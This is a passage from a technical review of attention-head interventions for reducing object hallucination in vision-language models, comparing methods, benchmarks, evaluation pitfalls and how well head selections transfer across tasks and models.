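| Adapter and penalty | 23.0 | 9.6 | 29.6 |

The adapter accounts for most of the improvement. The penalty alone lowered CHAIR_S by six points, but its effect on CHAIR_I could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

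### How much comes from shorter captions

The full method halved the length of the captions, and object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The training data encouraged shorter captions because COCO's reference captions are usually a single sentence. The preferred answer in each pair was therefore shorter as well as more accurate, and the model could lower its loss just by learning to stop early.

Other training methods show how much hallucination scores can fall when captions end earlier. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026), the EOS fine-tuning method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 51.4 to 41.0 percent and its average caption length from 101 to 83. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) found that, for three of four preference-trained models, ending the original model's captions earlier reproduced much of the reduction in CHAIR_I.

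Sandhu and colleagues tried to control for length by giving every method the same token limit. They included SPIN, which damps heads with low image attention, and visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which compares the model's predictions for the real picture with those for a noisy version. The table gives CHAIR_S in percent, with the average number of words in parentheses:

| Method | 64 tokens | 80 tokens | 128 tokens |
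|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.0 (49.5) | 36.5 (60.8) | 51.3 (84.2) |
| SPIN | 30.3 (48.8) | 36.8 (58.4) | 47.5 (78.2) |
| VCD | 29.0 (48.8) | 38.5 (60.4) | 51.0 (84.0) |
| Adapter only | 22.3 (28.4) | 26.5 (27.6) | 22.3 (45.0) |
| Adapter and penalty | 21.5 (27.9) | 23.0 (29.6) | 21.5 (43.7) |

The full method has the lowest score at every token limit, and its relative advantage over the unchanged model grows from 23 percent at 64 tokens to 58 percent at 128. Sandhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the original model drifts away from the image as it writes more. But a model that has learned to stop early would show the same growing advantage, because raising the limit mainly lengthens the other models' captions.

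Caption lengths are closer when the unchanged model is limited to 64 tokens (49.5 words) and the full method to 128 tokens (43.7 words). CHAIR_S is then 28.0 percent for the unchanged model and 21.5 percent for the full method, a gap of about twice the standard error. CHAIR_I is 10.7 and 9.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison is rough because the 64-token limit cuts off many of the unchanged model's captions, but it suggests that the adapter's benefit, apart from shortening captions, is much smaller than the main result.

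SPIN's poor result is also specific to this experiment, since Sarkar and colleagues and a later group both measured much larger reductions in hallucination with the same model.

### The random-head control

To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained the same adapter on 32 random heads, with the same number in each layer as the selected set. On a separate set of 200 images, CHAIR_S was 10.0 percent with the selected heads and 40.0 percent with the random heads, which was no better than the unchanged model.

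This control is stricter than the one for TF-HH, but it uses only one random set of heads. Kadir and Sonntag showed that the effects of layer-matched sets can differ greatly under steering and very little under masking, and it isn't clear whether retraining is more like steering or masking in this respect.

The random adapter's score is also suspiciously close to the original model's. It learned from the same short captions, so it should have shortened the model's captions and lowered CHAIR_S at least a little. Perhaps it learned almost nothing, in which case the selected heads might stand out because they help determine when a caption ends, not because they cause hallucinations. The two adapters' caption lengths would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them for these images.

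The selected heads' score of 10.0 percent is hard to reconcile with the adapter's 26.5 percent on the 400 images. The gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Easier images are unlikely to explain it either, because the unchanged model scored about the same on both sets. The 10.0 percent is the outlier, since the full method scored between 24 and 26 percent at every penalty threshold in another test on 200 images.

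The adapter may have written even shorter captions in the control experiment. If every faulty caption contained exactly one false mention, CHAIR_S divided by CHAIR_I would give the average number of objects named per caption. The ratio is 10.0/5.4 = 1.9 for the control and 26.5/10.4 = 2.5 for the 400 images.

The researchers may also have used different training runs or settings. With greedy decoding, raising the token limit alone can't shorten captions or lower CHAIR_S. Yet in the results at fixed token limits, the adapter's average caption length falls from 28.4 to 27.6 words when the limit rises from 64 to 80 tokens, and its CHAIR_S falls from 26.5 to 22.3 percent between 80 and 128 tokens. The 400-image result is therefore a safer estimate of the adapter's effect than the 75 percent reduction in the control.

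### Training heads to attend to the right region

Questions with short answers avoid the problem of caption length. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, used mostly such questions to test a method that retrains newer models through a few heads. For each training image, a segmentation model outlines what the text describes, such as "man wearing green shirt". The extra loss is

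−log (share of the selected heads' image attention inside the outline)

Raising this share from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the loss from 1.20 to 0.51. The method, sPMC, applies the loss only to heads that already respond strongly to the image and attend to the right region. These were 35 of 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 69 of 448 in Qwen3-VL-2B. The adapter isn't necessarily confined to these heads.

The table compares sPMC with ordinary LoRA training on the same data:

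| Model | Test | No training | Ordinary training | sPMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | POPE | 89.0 | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | HallusionBench | 44.1 | 35.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | POPE | 88.0 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 58.5 | 56.6 | 59.5 |

sPMC improves the 8-billion-parameter model by only 0.5 to 1 point, so most of its advantage over ordinary training comes from not damaging the model. The choice of heads still mattered in the smaller model, where training random heads from the same late layers lowered the average score by 3.9 points and training all heads lowered it by about 6 percent. Total attention to the image fell slightly after training, but more of it went to the relevant region.

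However, heads that attend to the right place aren't always the best to retrain. In *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find items in screenshots. They adapted 28 of its 112 key-value heads, each of which supplies keys and values to several query heads. With the largest images, accuracy was 37.4 percent when they chose heads by how strongly the training loss responded to them, 34.4 percent when they chose heads at random, and 32.9 percent when they chose heads whose attention matched the target region.

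Luo and colleagues also got their best result by changing only values, while changing only keys gave 29.6 percent. In TF-HH, changing only values had made hallucination worse. The adapter from Luo and colleagues did no such harm, possibly because it acts only on image tokens and leaves the value vectors of text tokens unchanged. The goals also differ, since learning to find a button may require new visual information, while TF-HH is meant only to shift a head's attention away from text.

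### Spreading image reading over more heads

Whereas TF-HH corrects a few harmful heads, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* that too few heads read the image and that training should involve more of them. When LLaVA-1.5 answered POPE questions wrongly, the heads that attended most to the image had weaker outputs than when it answered correctly, and those that attended least had stronger outputs.

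Their method, head-wise perturbation (HWP), multiplies every head's output during training by a random factor:

new output = (1 + 0.10 × ε) × output, with ε drawn evenly between −1 and 1

Each factor lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the model can't rely on any one head having exactly its usual strength. This is meant to make other heads carry the same information. The method is a milder form of dropout, which switches units off at random during training.

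HWP also trains only on the words that depend most on the image. It compares each word's score given the real picture with its score given random noise, and keeps the half with the largest differences. If "laptop" scores 14 with the picture and 6 with noise, while "the" scores 15 and 14.8, the differences are 8 and 0.2, so "laptop" is much more likely to be kept.

The researchers trained LoRA adapters on 21,500 examples and generated captions of up to 256 tokens. CHAIR_S in percent was:

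| Model | No training | Ordinary training | SPIN | HWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 20.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 42.8 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4 | 28.2 | 30.6 | 26.4 |

More than half of the improvement in each model comes from ordinary training on the same examples. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, adding only the noise lowered CHAIR_S from 28.6 to 23.0 percent, and adding only the word selection lowered it to 22.0. The paper reports neither caption length nor recall, so some of these gains could come from shorter captions.

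Ordinary training reduced hallucination here but increased it for Yang and colleagues and for Deng and colleagues. The data may explain much of the difference, since Yang and colleagues reused the instructions LLaVA had already learned from, whereas Wang, Wu and colleagues used a new set. A method that retrains heads therefore has to beat a model given ordinary training on the same examples, not just the original model.

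The evidence that HWP works by spreading image reading across more heads is weaker than the evidence that it lowers CHAIR_S. After training, more heads attended to the image on POPE questions, but heads can attend to the image without affecting the answer. Blocking the newly attentive heads' access to the image would show whether the model uses them. If hallucinations then returned, that would be good evidence for HWP's premise. If they didn't, the noise may just reduce overfitting in general, and a few harmful heads could still be the main problem.

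## Measuring what an intervention costs

A method can lower CHAIR scores and still make captions worse. The model may repeat itself, leave out real objects or replace old errors with new ones, and it may also run more slowly. CHAIR doesn't measure most of these problems, and one of them can improve the score.

### Repetition

To see what changing attention does to the text, Zohrabi and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 COCO images twice with greedy decoding, once normally and once with an attention intervention. They don't say which intervention they used. The averages per caption were:

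| Measure | No intervention | Attention intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Number of different tokens | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Two-token sequences that repeat an earlier one (%) | 9.4 | 15.4 |
| Longest repeated passage in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

The captions became longer but used fewer different words. In the worst cases the model repeated itself. It normally described a pan of rice, broccoli and tomatoes correctly, but with the intervention it wrote "rice pilaf with rice" over and over.

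These averages probably reflect both a few captions that loop until the 512-token limit and milder repetition in many others. A looping caption is about 420 tokens longer than a normal one, so one in 90 would explain the whole increase in length. But that would lower the average number of different tokens by less than one, and the actual drop was more than four. Reporting the share of captions that loop, as well as the averages, would separate the two problems.

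*Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, 2026) compared several methods by the share of six-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. In LLaVA-1.5, this share was 0.17 percent for the unchanged model, 0.84 percent for AttnReal, which moves attention from the caption so far to the image, and 2.72 percent for PAI. A likely reason is that more attention to the image leaves less for the caption, which the model needs to keep track of what it has already described. Methods that don't change attention can also cause repetition. DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of late and early layers, raised the share in Shikra from 0.04 to 28.6 percent.

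### How repetition lowers CHAIR_I

CHAIR_I counts every mention of an object, so repeating a real object improves the score. If a caption has 10 object mentions and 2 are false, CHAIR_I is 2/10, or 20 percent. If the model then mentions a real pair of scissors ten more times, CHAIR_I falls to 2/20, or 10 percent, although the caption contains the same two errors. Counting each object once per caption would prevent this.

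Wu and colleagues show a similar case, in which LLaVA-1.5 with PAI kept repeating that the scissors were on a table. Their overall results also fit this explanation. PAI had a lower CHAIR_I than their own method, CAS (10.1 against 12.2 percent), but a slightly higher CHAIR_S (37.4 against 35.8 percent).

Extra mentions of real objects can't lower CHAIR_S directly, but a loop can lower it indirectly. A model that keeps mentioning the scissors never reaches the later part of the description, where false objects are more common.

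### Missing objects

Recall, the share of real objects that a caption names, shows what the model has left out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaVBoost*, tested how strongly a method can amplify image attention before recall suffers. Their method multiplies the raw attention scores of image tokens by a factor that varies from word to word, up to a fixed maximum. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

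| Maximum factor | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.8 | 10.6 | 75.3 |
| 1.3 | 46.0 | 8.4 | 75.2 |
| 1.5 | 33.6 | 7.4 | 71.9 |
| 1.7 | 21.0 | 4.5 | 65.6 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 55.9 |

Judged by CHAIR alone, a maximum of 2.0 looks best by far. But if CHAIR_I is roughly the share of named objects that are not in the image, the F1 scores imply that recall fell from about 65 percent without the intervention to 39 percent at this setting. In InternVL3.5-8B, F1 stayed close to 75 percent over the same range, so a strength that is safe for one model may not be for another.

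F1 alone can also hide a loss of recall. A model with 80 percent precision and 70 percent recall has the same F1, 74.7 percent, as a model with 95 percent precision and 61.5 percent recall, but the second model names about an eighth fewer real objects. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use, so readers need to see recall separately. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) reports that nearly all the methods it compared lowered recall.

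An intervention can greatly reduce how many of the objects in an image a model names. Wu and colleagues tested PAI in Shikra on AMBER, a benchmark with more complete object labels than COCO. The share of responses with a hallucination fell from 48.5 to 21.4 percent, but the share of labeled objects that the model named also fell, from 51.4 to 33.5 percent.

Caption length matters too, as Sandhu and colleagues showed with their adapter. One check is to cut all captions to the same length before scoring them. When Wu and colleagues kept only the first 64 tokens, CAS still lowered CHAIR_S in LLaVA-1.5 from 43.4 to 30.8 percent. In Qwen-VL, CHAIR_S fell only from 30.4 to 28.4 percent, whereas with full captions it fell from 50.8 to 38.0 percent. CAS may have helped mainly in the later part of Qwen-VL's captions, or it may have made them shorter. Reporting the average lengths would help distinguish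 these explanations.

### New errors

An intervention can introduce new hallucinations even when it lowers the total number. Zhang and colleagues looked for new ones in LLaVA-NeXT-7B's descriptions of 200 AMBER images. They amplified attention to all image tokens by a fixed factor of 1.2 and used another model, GPT-5-mini, to identify false words in the descriptions from before and after the change.

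The original descriptions contained 520 false words. Amplification removed 358 of them (69 percent) but also created 302 new ones, so the total fell by only 11 percent, to 464.

Amplification may not have caused all of these changes. Any intervention that alters the wording will remove some errors and add others, as would sampling a second description from the unchanged model. Comparing the results with such a second sample would show how many of the 302 new errors are due to amplification. The counts also depend on the rules used. An error counted as removed even if the model had only stopped mentioning the object, and the researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat doubtful cases as new errors.

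A stronger factor, up to 1.6, removed 135 of the 162 remaining errors. Weakening attention to the instruction removed another 22. These counts don't include any new errors that the stronger changes created.

Relying more on the image doesn't reduce hallucination in every model. CAS adds a vector to the outputs of feed-forward networks in four layers, and Wu and colleagues derived one such vector from cases where image and text disagree. Adding this vector should make a model rely more on the image, and subtracting it should make the model rely more on the text. In LLaVA-1.5, adding twice the vector lowered CHAIR_S from 57.6 to 18.8 percent. In Qwen-VL, adding the vector once raised CHAIR_S from 50.8 to 53.8 percent, while subtracting twice the vector lowered it to 21.0 percent. The researchers don't report F1 for these settings, so the lowest scores could partly come from the models leaving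 out objects that are in the image.

An intervention can also weaken a model's other abilities. *CAI* (2025) found that changing too many heads disrupted functions unrelated to vision. MACI, the method of Jiang and colleagues, made some models less accurate on ordinary questions. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) tested six methods on three models and found that improvements on hallucination benchmarks didn't reliably carry over to MMStar, a broader test that includes mathematics and science. The direction of the effect varied by model and type of question.

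### Acting only on risky words

If a fixed factor is too weak for some words and too strong for others, the strength should vary. The method of Zhang and colleagues, which they renamed SAVAA, estimates the risk of each word as

risk = α × H + (1 − α) × (1 − G)

H is the model's uncertainty about the word, measured as entropy and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. G is the highest probability that the logit lens gives the word at any image token. The risk then sets the factor for the next word:

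factor = 1 + (maximum − 1) × min(1, risk/γ)

For Qwen3-VL-8B, α and γ are both 0.6 and the maximum factor is 1.3. A word with H = 0.2 and G = 0.1 has a risk of 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48, so the factor for the next word is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24. A word with H = 0.05 and G = 0.9 has a risk of 0.07, so the factor is 1.04.

SAVAA also divides the attention scores of the instruction by a fixed number. It lowered CHAIR_S from 33.8 to 28.8 percent in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, from 58.8 to 46.0 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 41.4 to 34.4 percent in InternVL3.5-8B, while F1 changed by less than one point. By GPT-5-mini's count, Qwen3-VL's captions had 13 percent fewer false words even though they were slightly longer, so shorter captions can't explain the improvement.

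The evidence that varying the strength is responsible is weaker. In the same experiment, PAI raised CHAIR_S in LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, but Zhang and colleagues ran it with α = 0.2, a setting that had also failed to help in LLaVA-1.5. They didn't run the most direct comparison, which would combine a fixed factor with the same change to the instruction's scores. Weakening attention to the instruction had, by itself, already lowered CHAIR_S in Qwen3-VL to 52.4 percent.

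The design also has two oddities. The factor depends on the previous word, so the risk of "a" determines the strength for "bench". The method multiplies raw scores, so a factor of 1.24 changes an image token's score from −2 to −2.48, which reduces the token's weight.

Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, use a stricter condition in a method called context-aware attention intervention. It changes attention only in the late layers, and only if the logit lens shows high entropy at the layer before. Where it acts, the new score of an image token is

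new score = s + w × |s|

where w depends on how similar the image token is to the current text token. The researchers obtain w by applying a sigmoid function to the cosine similarity, which restricts it to values between 0.27 and 0.73. The method is therefore selective about when it acts but much less so about where, because even the least relevant image token gets more than a third of the largest possible boost.

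In LLaVA-1.5, with a limit of 128 tokens, this change to attention lowered CHAIR_S from 56.6 to 43.6 percent. Subtracting a text-only prediction, as PAI does, lowered it to 39.6 percent. In InstructBLIP, even the full method lowered it only from 54.2 to 52.8 percent. Lei and colleagues argue that acting selectively preserves fluency, but their main caption results don't include recall or a measure of repetition.

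*Conscious Gaze* (2025) provides some direct evidence for this argument. Its method acts on about half of the words, and hallucinations were three times as common at those words as at the others (24.2 against 8.1 percent). Acting on only those words left fluency ratings almost unchanged (7.0 and 7.1), whereas acting on every word lowered them to 5.8 and made the text less varied.

However, a model can hallucinate with low uncertainty. Lei and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA-1.5 wrote "plane" with low entropy although there was no plane, so their method didn't act. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when LLaVA-NeXT wrote that someone was facing the "camera", so SAVAA also checks whether the image tokens support the word.

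### Speed and memory

Methods that read or edit attention weights, such as AD-HH, can't use FlashAttention because it never stores those weights. FlashAttention computes a head's output in small blocks and updates the result after each one. According to *FlashAttention* (2022), this makes it two to four times as fast as standard attention, which stores the weights for every pair of positions.

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) measured the time and memory added by attention steering in Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, with inputs averaging 4,362 tokens. PASTA, which edits the attention matrix, increased the time per input from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and peak memory from 27.6 to 50.8 gigabytes. Changing the key vectors before the attention step added only 0.03 seconds and works with FlashAttention.

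The penalty should be smaller for methods that change attention only while the model generates its answer. At each step, a head computes one row of weights for the new token, whereas processing a prompt of 4,362 tokens requires a matrix of about 19 million entries per head. In principle, a program could use FlashAttention for the prompt and standard attention for the answer.

Published timings also depend on what a method does besides changing attention. Lei and colleagues measured 89.6 milliseconds per token for unmodified LLaVA-1.5, 91.0 for PAI's change to attention alone and 123.6 for full PAI, which also runs the model a second time. Wu and colleagues measured a larger relative increase for full PAI, from 29.7 to 56.4 milliseconds. If the unmodified models in these tests used standard attention, the comparisons leave out the slowdown from giving up FlashAttention.

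Some methods can avoid the problem. AllPath, for example, multiplies the outputs of a fixed set of heads, which FlashAttention still provides. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025) replaces attention scores with the lengths of the key vectors, because many recent models use FlashAttention. New software may also help. *Flashlight* (2025) automatically generates fast code for modified forms of attention, and *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) aims to supply hallucination detectors with attention measurements with little overhead.

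### Filtering captions instead of changing the model

Zohrabi and colleagues avoid changing the model's internal computations altogether. They use their detector, HaloProbe, in two ways. In the first, the model writes a caption normally, the detector marks the object words it considers false, and GPT-5 removes them with as few other changes as possible. GPT-5 works from the text alone. With greedy decoding, the results were:

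| Model | CHAIR_S before → after (%) | CHAIR_I before → after (%) | F1 before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.6 → 17.6 | 15.2 → 5.2 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 → 12.2 | 8.0 → 4.3 | 74.6 → 74.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 → 16.6 | 8.7 → 5.1 | 74.5 → 75.7 |

The other approach needs no editor. The model writes five possible continuations of 20 tokens each, keeps the one with the best score and repeats the process. Leaving out a small adjustment for the detector's confidence, the score is

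number of false objects − 0.1 × number of correct objects

with lower values better. A continuation with one false and three correct objects scores 0.7, so it loses to one with a single correct object, which scores −0.1. This method lowered CHAIR_S in LLaVA-1.5 from 52.0 to 25.2 percent, and F1 rose from 74.6 to 76.1 percent.

These large reductions came with no drop in F1, but attention heads may have contributed little to them. When Zohrabi and colleagues removed the attention measurements from the detector, leaving mainly position, repetition and confidence, editing still lowered CHAIR_S in LLaVA-1.5 to 20.0 percent. When they removed position and repetition instead, CHAIR_S was 37.4 percent. They don't report F1 for these versions, and a detector that relies on position may delete more real objects near the end of a caption.

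GPT-5 may also do more than delete the marked words. In LLaVA-1.5, 7.5 percent of the words the detector accepted were false, so removing only the marked words should leave a CHAIR_I of about 7.5 percent, but the reported figure is 5.2 percent. Different images could account for the gap, or GPT-5 may have removed neighboring objects along with the marked ones, for example by dropping a whole sentence. Having GPT-5 edit captions with randomly marked objects would help measure its own effect.

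Filtering also requires extra computation. Editing requires a second large model, writing five continuations multiplies the computation needed for generation, and the full detector needs attention weights from every head. The researchers didn't apply their repetition measures to the filtered captions, so the evidence that these captions remain fluent comes from examples.

HaloProbe's lead over other methods is uncertain too. Zohrabi and colleagues reran PAI but copied the figures for AD-HH, AllPath, EAZY and heads-guided intervention from the original papers. Those papers used different samples of images, and AD-HH's figure comes from captions limited to 128 tokens instead of 512.

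### Minimum measurements for a credible claim

A study that claims to reduce hallucination in captions should compare the changed and unchanged models on the same images, with the same prompt and token limit. It should choose its settings on separate images, rerun competing methods and give margins of error. It also needs at least these measurements:

| Measurement | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
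| CHAIR_S, and CHAIR_I with each object counted once | False objects hidden by repeated mentions of real ones |
| Recall and F1 | Missing objects |
| Average length, and CHAIR at equal length | Gains that come from shorter captions |
| Repeated sequences, and the share of captions that loop | Loss of fluency |
| False words removed, left and created, compared with a second sample from the unchanged model | New hallucinations |
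| Accuracy on ordinary questions and a broader test | Damage to other abilities |
| Time per token and peak memory, compared with the unchanged model running FlashAttention | Slower or more expensive use |

Wu and colleagues come closest to this standard because they report F1, repetition, scores at equal length and time per token. But they tested only models from 2023 and didn't count how many of the remaining errors were new.

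## Testing whether the same heads serve other prompts, tasks and models

A list of heads usually comes from one model, one set of images and one kind of prompt, and so do the measurements of any harm from changing those heads. Anyone who wants to reuse the list therefore has to ask whether the same heads would rank highest with new images, whether they would with a differently worded question, whether they still matter on another task, and whether the heads at the same positions do the same job in another model. The answers can differ, so a list needs a separate test for each question.

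### Overlap and rank correlation

Top-k overlap is the number of heads that appear in the top k of two rankings. Two random sets of k heads from a model with N heads share k²/N on average, which is about nine for 100 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 heads. Chance overlap is much larger when there are fewer heads to choose from. When Kadir and Sonntag compared head sets in eight other models, a random set of 100 shared up to 78 heads with a selected set. Choosing from only 128 heads would explain this (100²/128 ≈ 78), and 128 is the number of heads that Wang and colleagues could measure in Qwen3.5-4B.

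Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of heads and d is the difference between a head's two ranks. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If two rankings of five heads differ only in the order of the top two, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, although the top-1 overlap is zero. Most heads in a real model are ones that no method would change, so ρ can be high even if the rankings differ on the few heads that a method would change. Some papers report Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores instead of the ranks.

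### New images and new wording

Kadir and Sonntag measured how many of Qwen3-VL-8B's top 100 heads stayed the same when they changed one part of the selection procedure:

| What changed | Median number of shared heads | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Images (comics or photographs) | 84 | 78–91 |
| Question (about a position or an object) | 55 | 35–79 |
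| Tokens whose attention they measured | 49 | 36–79 |

The first row shows that random variation between samples replaces at most four heads, so it can't explain the other differences.

The median for the question type combines two very different results. Only 35 to 37 heads stayed the same when the attention came from the last token of the prompt, compared with 73 to 79 when it came from the words of the question. Perhaps the last token is more sensitive because the model uses it to prepare its answer, and the two questions call for different kinds of answer. In the earlier masking tests, the model also depended most on the heads found from question words, which is another reason to prefer them.

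Short lists of heads can be less stable than long ones. When the questions were about objects and attention was measured from the question words, comics and photographs gave the same top head and shared 85 of the top 100. But for lists of three to eight heads, the overlap was only about a third. Kang and colleagues' top three localization heads stayed the same under different thresholds, but that test didn't change the type of image or question.

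It is unclear whether the heads that drop out matter. Kadir and Sonntag masked the 15 heads selected with either the comics or the photographs, but not both, and found no measurable effect. Masking random groups of 9 to 29 shared heads had no measurable effect either, so masking so few heads can't show whether they matter.

Attention maps can also change between datasets when the model stays the same. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied nine LLaVA models, mainly with counting questions. On these questions, attention to the image was high in the first layers, dropped, and then rose again in later layers. On POPE and MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, the distinctive patterns were mostly in the first few layers. Bi and colleagues think counting questions require the model to find an object and then attend to the whole image again. A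 ranking of heads by image attention may therefore depend on how many steps the question requires.

### New tasks

On a new task, it matters less whether a ranking would select the same heads than whether changing the old ones still helps. Jiang, Wu and colleagues tested this with the driving heads they had found using questions that assume a wrong object. They removed the same heads on questions that assume a wrong attribute, such as a color, or a wrong relation between objects. They also tried SCI, a second benchmark, in which the text replaces an object in the image with a different one. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false premise, before and after the removal:

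| Model | Attributes | Relations | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.4 → 48.4 | 56.9 → 47.4 | 64.0 → 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7 → 44.3 | 58.8 → 55.5 | 44.6 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 65.4 → 33.0 | 67.7 → 47.7 | 94.8 → 76.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.9 → 59.1 | 80.3 → 62.3 | 94.0 → 75.6 |
| LLaVA-7B | 94.3 → 77.4 | 92.5 → 79.5 | 99.2 → 95.0 |

The rate fell in all 15 cases, but the drop ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. In LLaVA-NeXT, errors about attributes halved, as errors about objects had. In Qwen3-VL, errors about relations hardly changed.

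The heads clearly affect more than the questions Jiang, Wu and colleagues used to find them, but the evidence has two gaps. The paper reports a comparison with random heads only for wrong objects. On SCI, the judge checked only whether an answer followed the false premise, so a nonsensical answer could count as an improvement.

All of these tasks also involve a false statement in the prompt. The heads are less likely to transfer to a different kind of error, since AD-HH's heads, which were selected on captions, had no effect on POPE's yes-or-no questions in an independent test.

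Pointer heads, which attend to the right photograph among several, transfer between two tasks. Park, Yu and colleagues found them with questions about captions, then tested the best one in each model on Visual Haystacks, which asks whether the image with one object also contains another. With ten images to choose from, this head gave the right image the most attention in 79 to 84 percent of cases in the four main models. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a model trained to search for images, chose the right image in 75 percent of cases. The best head on the first task was also the best on the second in both 8-billion-parameter models, and it ranked second and third in the two smaller ones.

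In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that specialize in particular steps of reasoning. They broke 1,409 visual questions into 5,744 subquestions and assigned each subquestion to one of eight functions, such as recognizing objects, doing mathematics or drawing an inference. For every head and function, they trained a linear classifier to tell, from the head's output and the average output of its layer, whether the model was answering a subquestion of that kind.

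In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7 percent of the heads reached an accuracy above 90 percent for any function, and 18 percent of the functional heads served more than one. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the ranking of heads changed noticeably when the researchers left the original question or the earlier steps out of the prompt.

The researchers then removed object-recognition heads on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge about a picture, and mathematics heads on CLEVR-Math, which asks for simple arithmetic about drawn shapes. Accuracy in percent, on 200 questions from each, was:

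| Model | OK-VQA before → after | CLEVR-Math before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 21 → 18 | 14 → 14 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 20 → 21 | 14 → 13 |

Removing the object-recognition heads had a large effect in only one of the six models. The mathematics heads mattered in three, although the Gemma models' accuracy was so low to begin with that their results are almost uninformative. The table doesn't show the effect of removing random heads, so the collapse of Qwen2.5-VL-3B could also come from general damage to the model. As with writer heads, the model may not use the information that a classifier can read from a head's output.

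Removing Bi and colleagues' visual heads may also damage the model more generally. In two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models, removing the top 20 heads in the first third of the layers lowered POPE accuracy by at least 28 points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by at most 4. Removing the top 30 left accuracy at 19 and 30 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The models must often have stopped giving valid answers, so these early heads do more than supply visual evidence.

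Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also selected a small set of heads, which they call CoRe heads, by where the heads attend. According to Kadir and Sonntag, Sun's team tested the set by comparing the effect of removing top-ranked heads with the effect of removing lower-ranked ones. If the two groups lie in different layers, this is a weaker control than removing random heads from the same layers as the top-ranked ones.

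### Other models

Bi and colleagues scored attention heads in nine models by how much attention they put on the image and how concentrated that attention was. The correlation between models' head scores was above 0.8 when the models were built on the same language model (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 3 or Phi-3) and below 0.1 when they were built on different ones.

Park, Yu and colleagues compared pointer heads in newer models. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B have different vision encoders and training data but the same language model, and so do the two 4-billion-parameter versions. The last two columns give the number of shared heads:

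| Pair of models | Rank correlation | Top 3 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.92 | 3 | 86 |
| InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 3 | 80 |
| InternVL3.5-8B and InternVL3.5-4B | 0.95 | 2 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.94 | 2 | 85 |
| InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.92 | 2 | 82 |
| InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.90 | 2 | 75 |

Pointer heads cluster in the middle layers of all four models, which by itself would produce some overlap. The same ten layers contain 71 to 82 of each model's top 100 heads. If the heads were positioned randomly within those layers, two models would share about 20 of them, far fewer than the 75 to 86 in the table.

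Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, compared vision-language models with the language models they came from. They gave each model a context, a question and an answer that was either true or hallucinated. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish true answers from hallucinated ones using a single head's output at the last token of the answer. The head's Truth Score is the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples.

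A language model's scores had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.98 with those of its vision-language descendants when the models received examples from the same dataset. Some of these tests gave the descendants only text or a black image, which makes agreement easier. In a harder test that used a different dataset for each model, the correlation between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants was still 0.51 to 0.64. The unrelated Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.08 with Vicuna.

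Choi and colleagues also used the scores to reduce hallucination. Their method, TruthProbe, multiplies each head's output by a factor, which for captions is

factor = 1 + λ × (Truth Score − average Truth Score in the layer)

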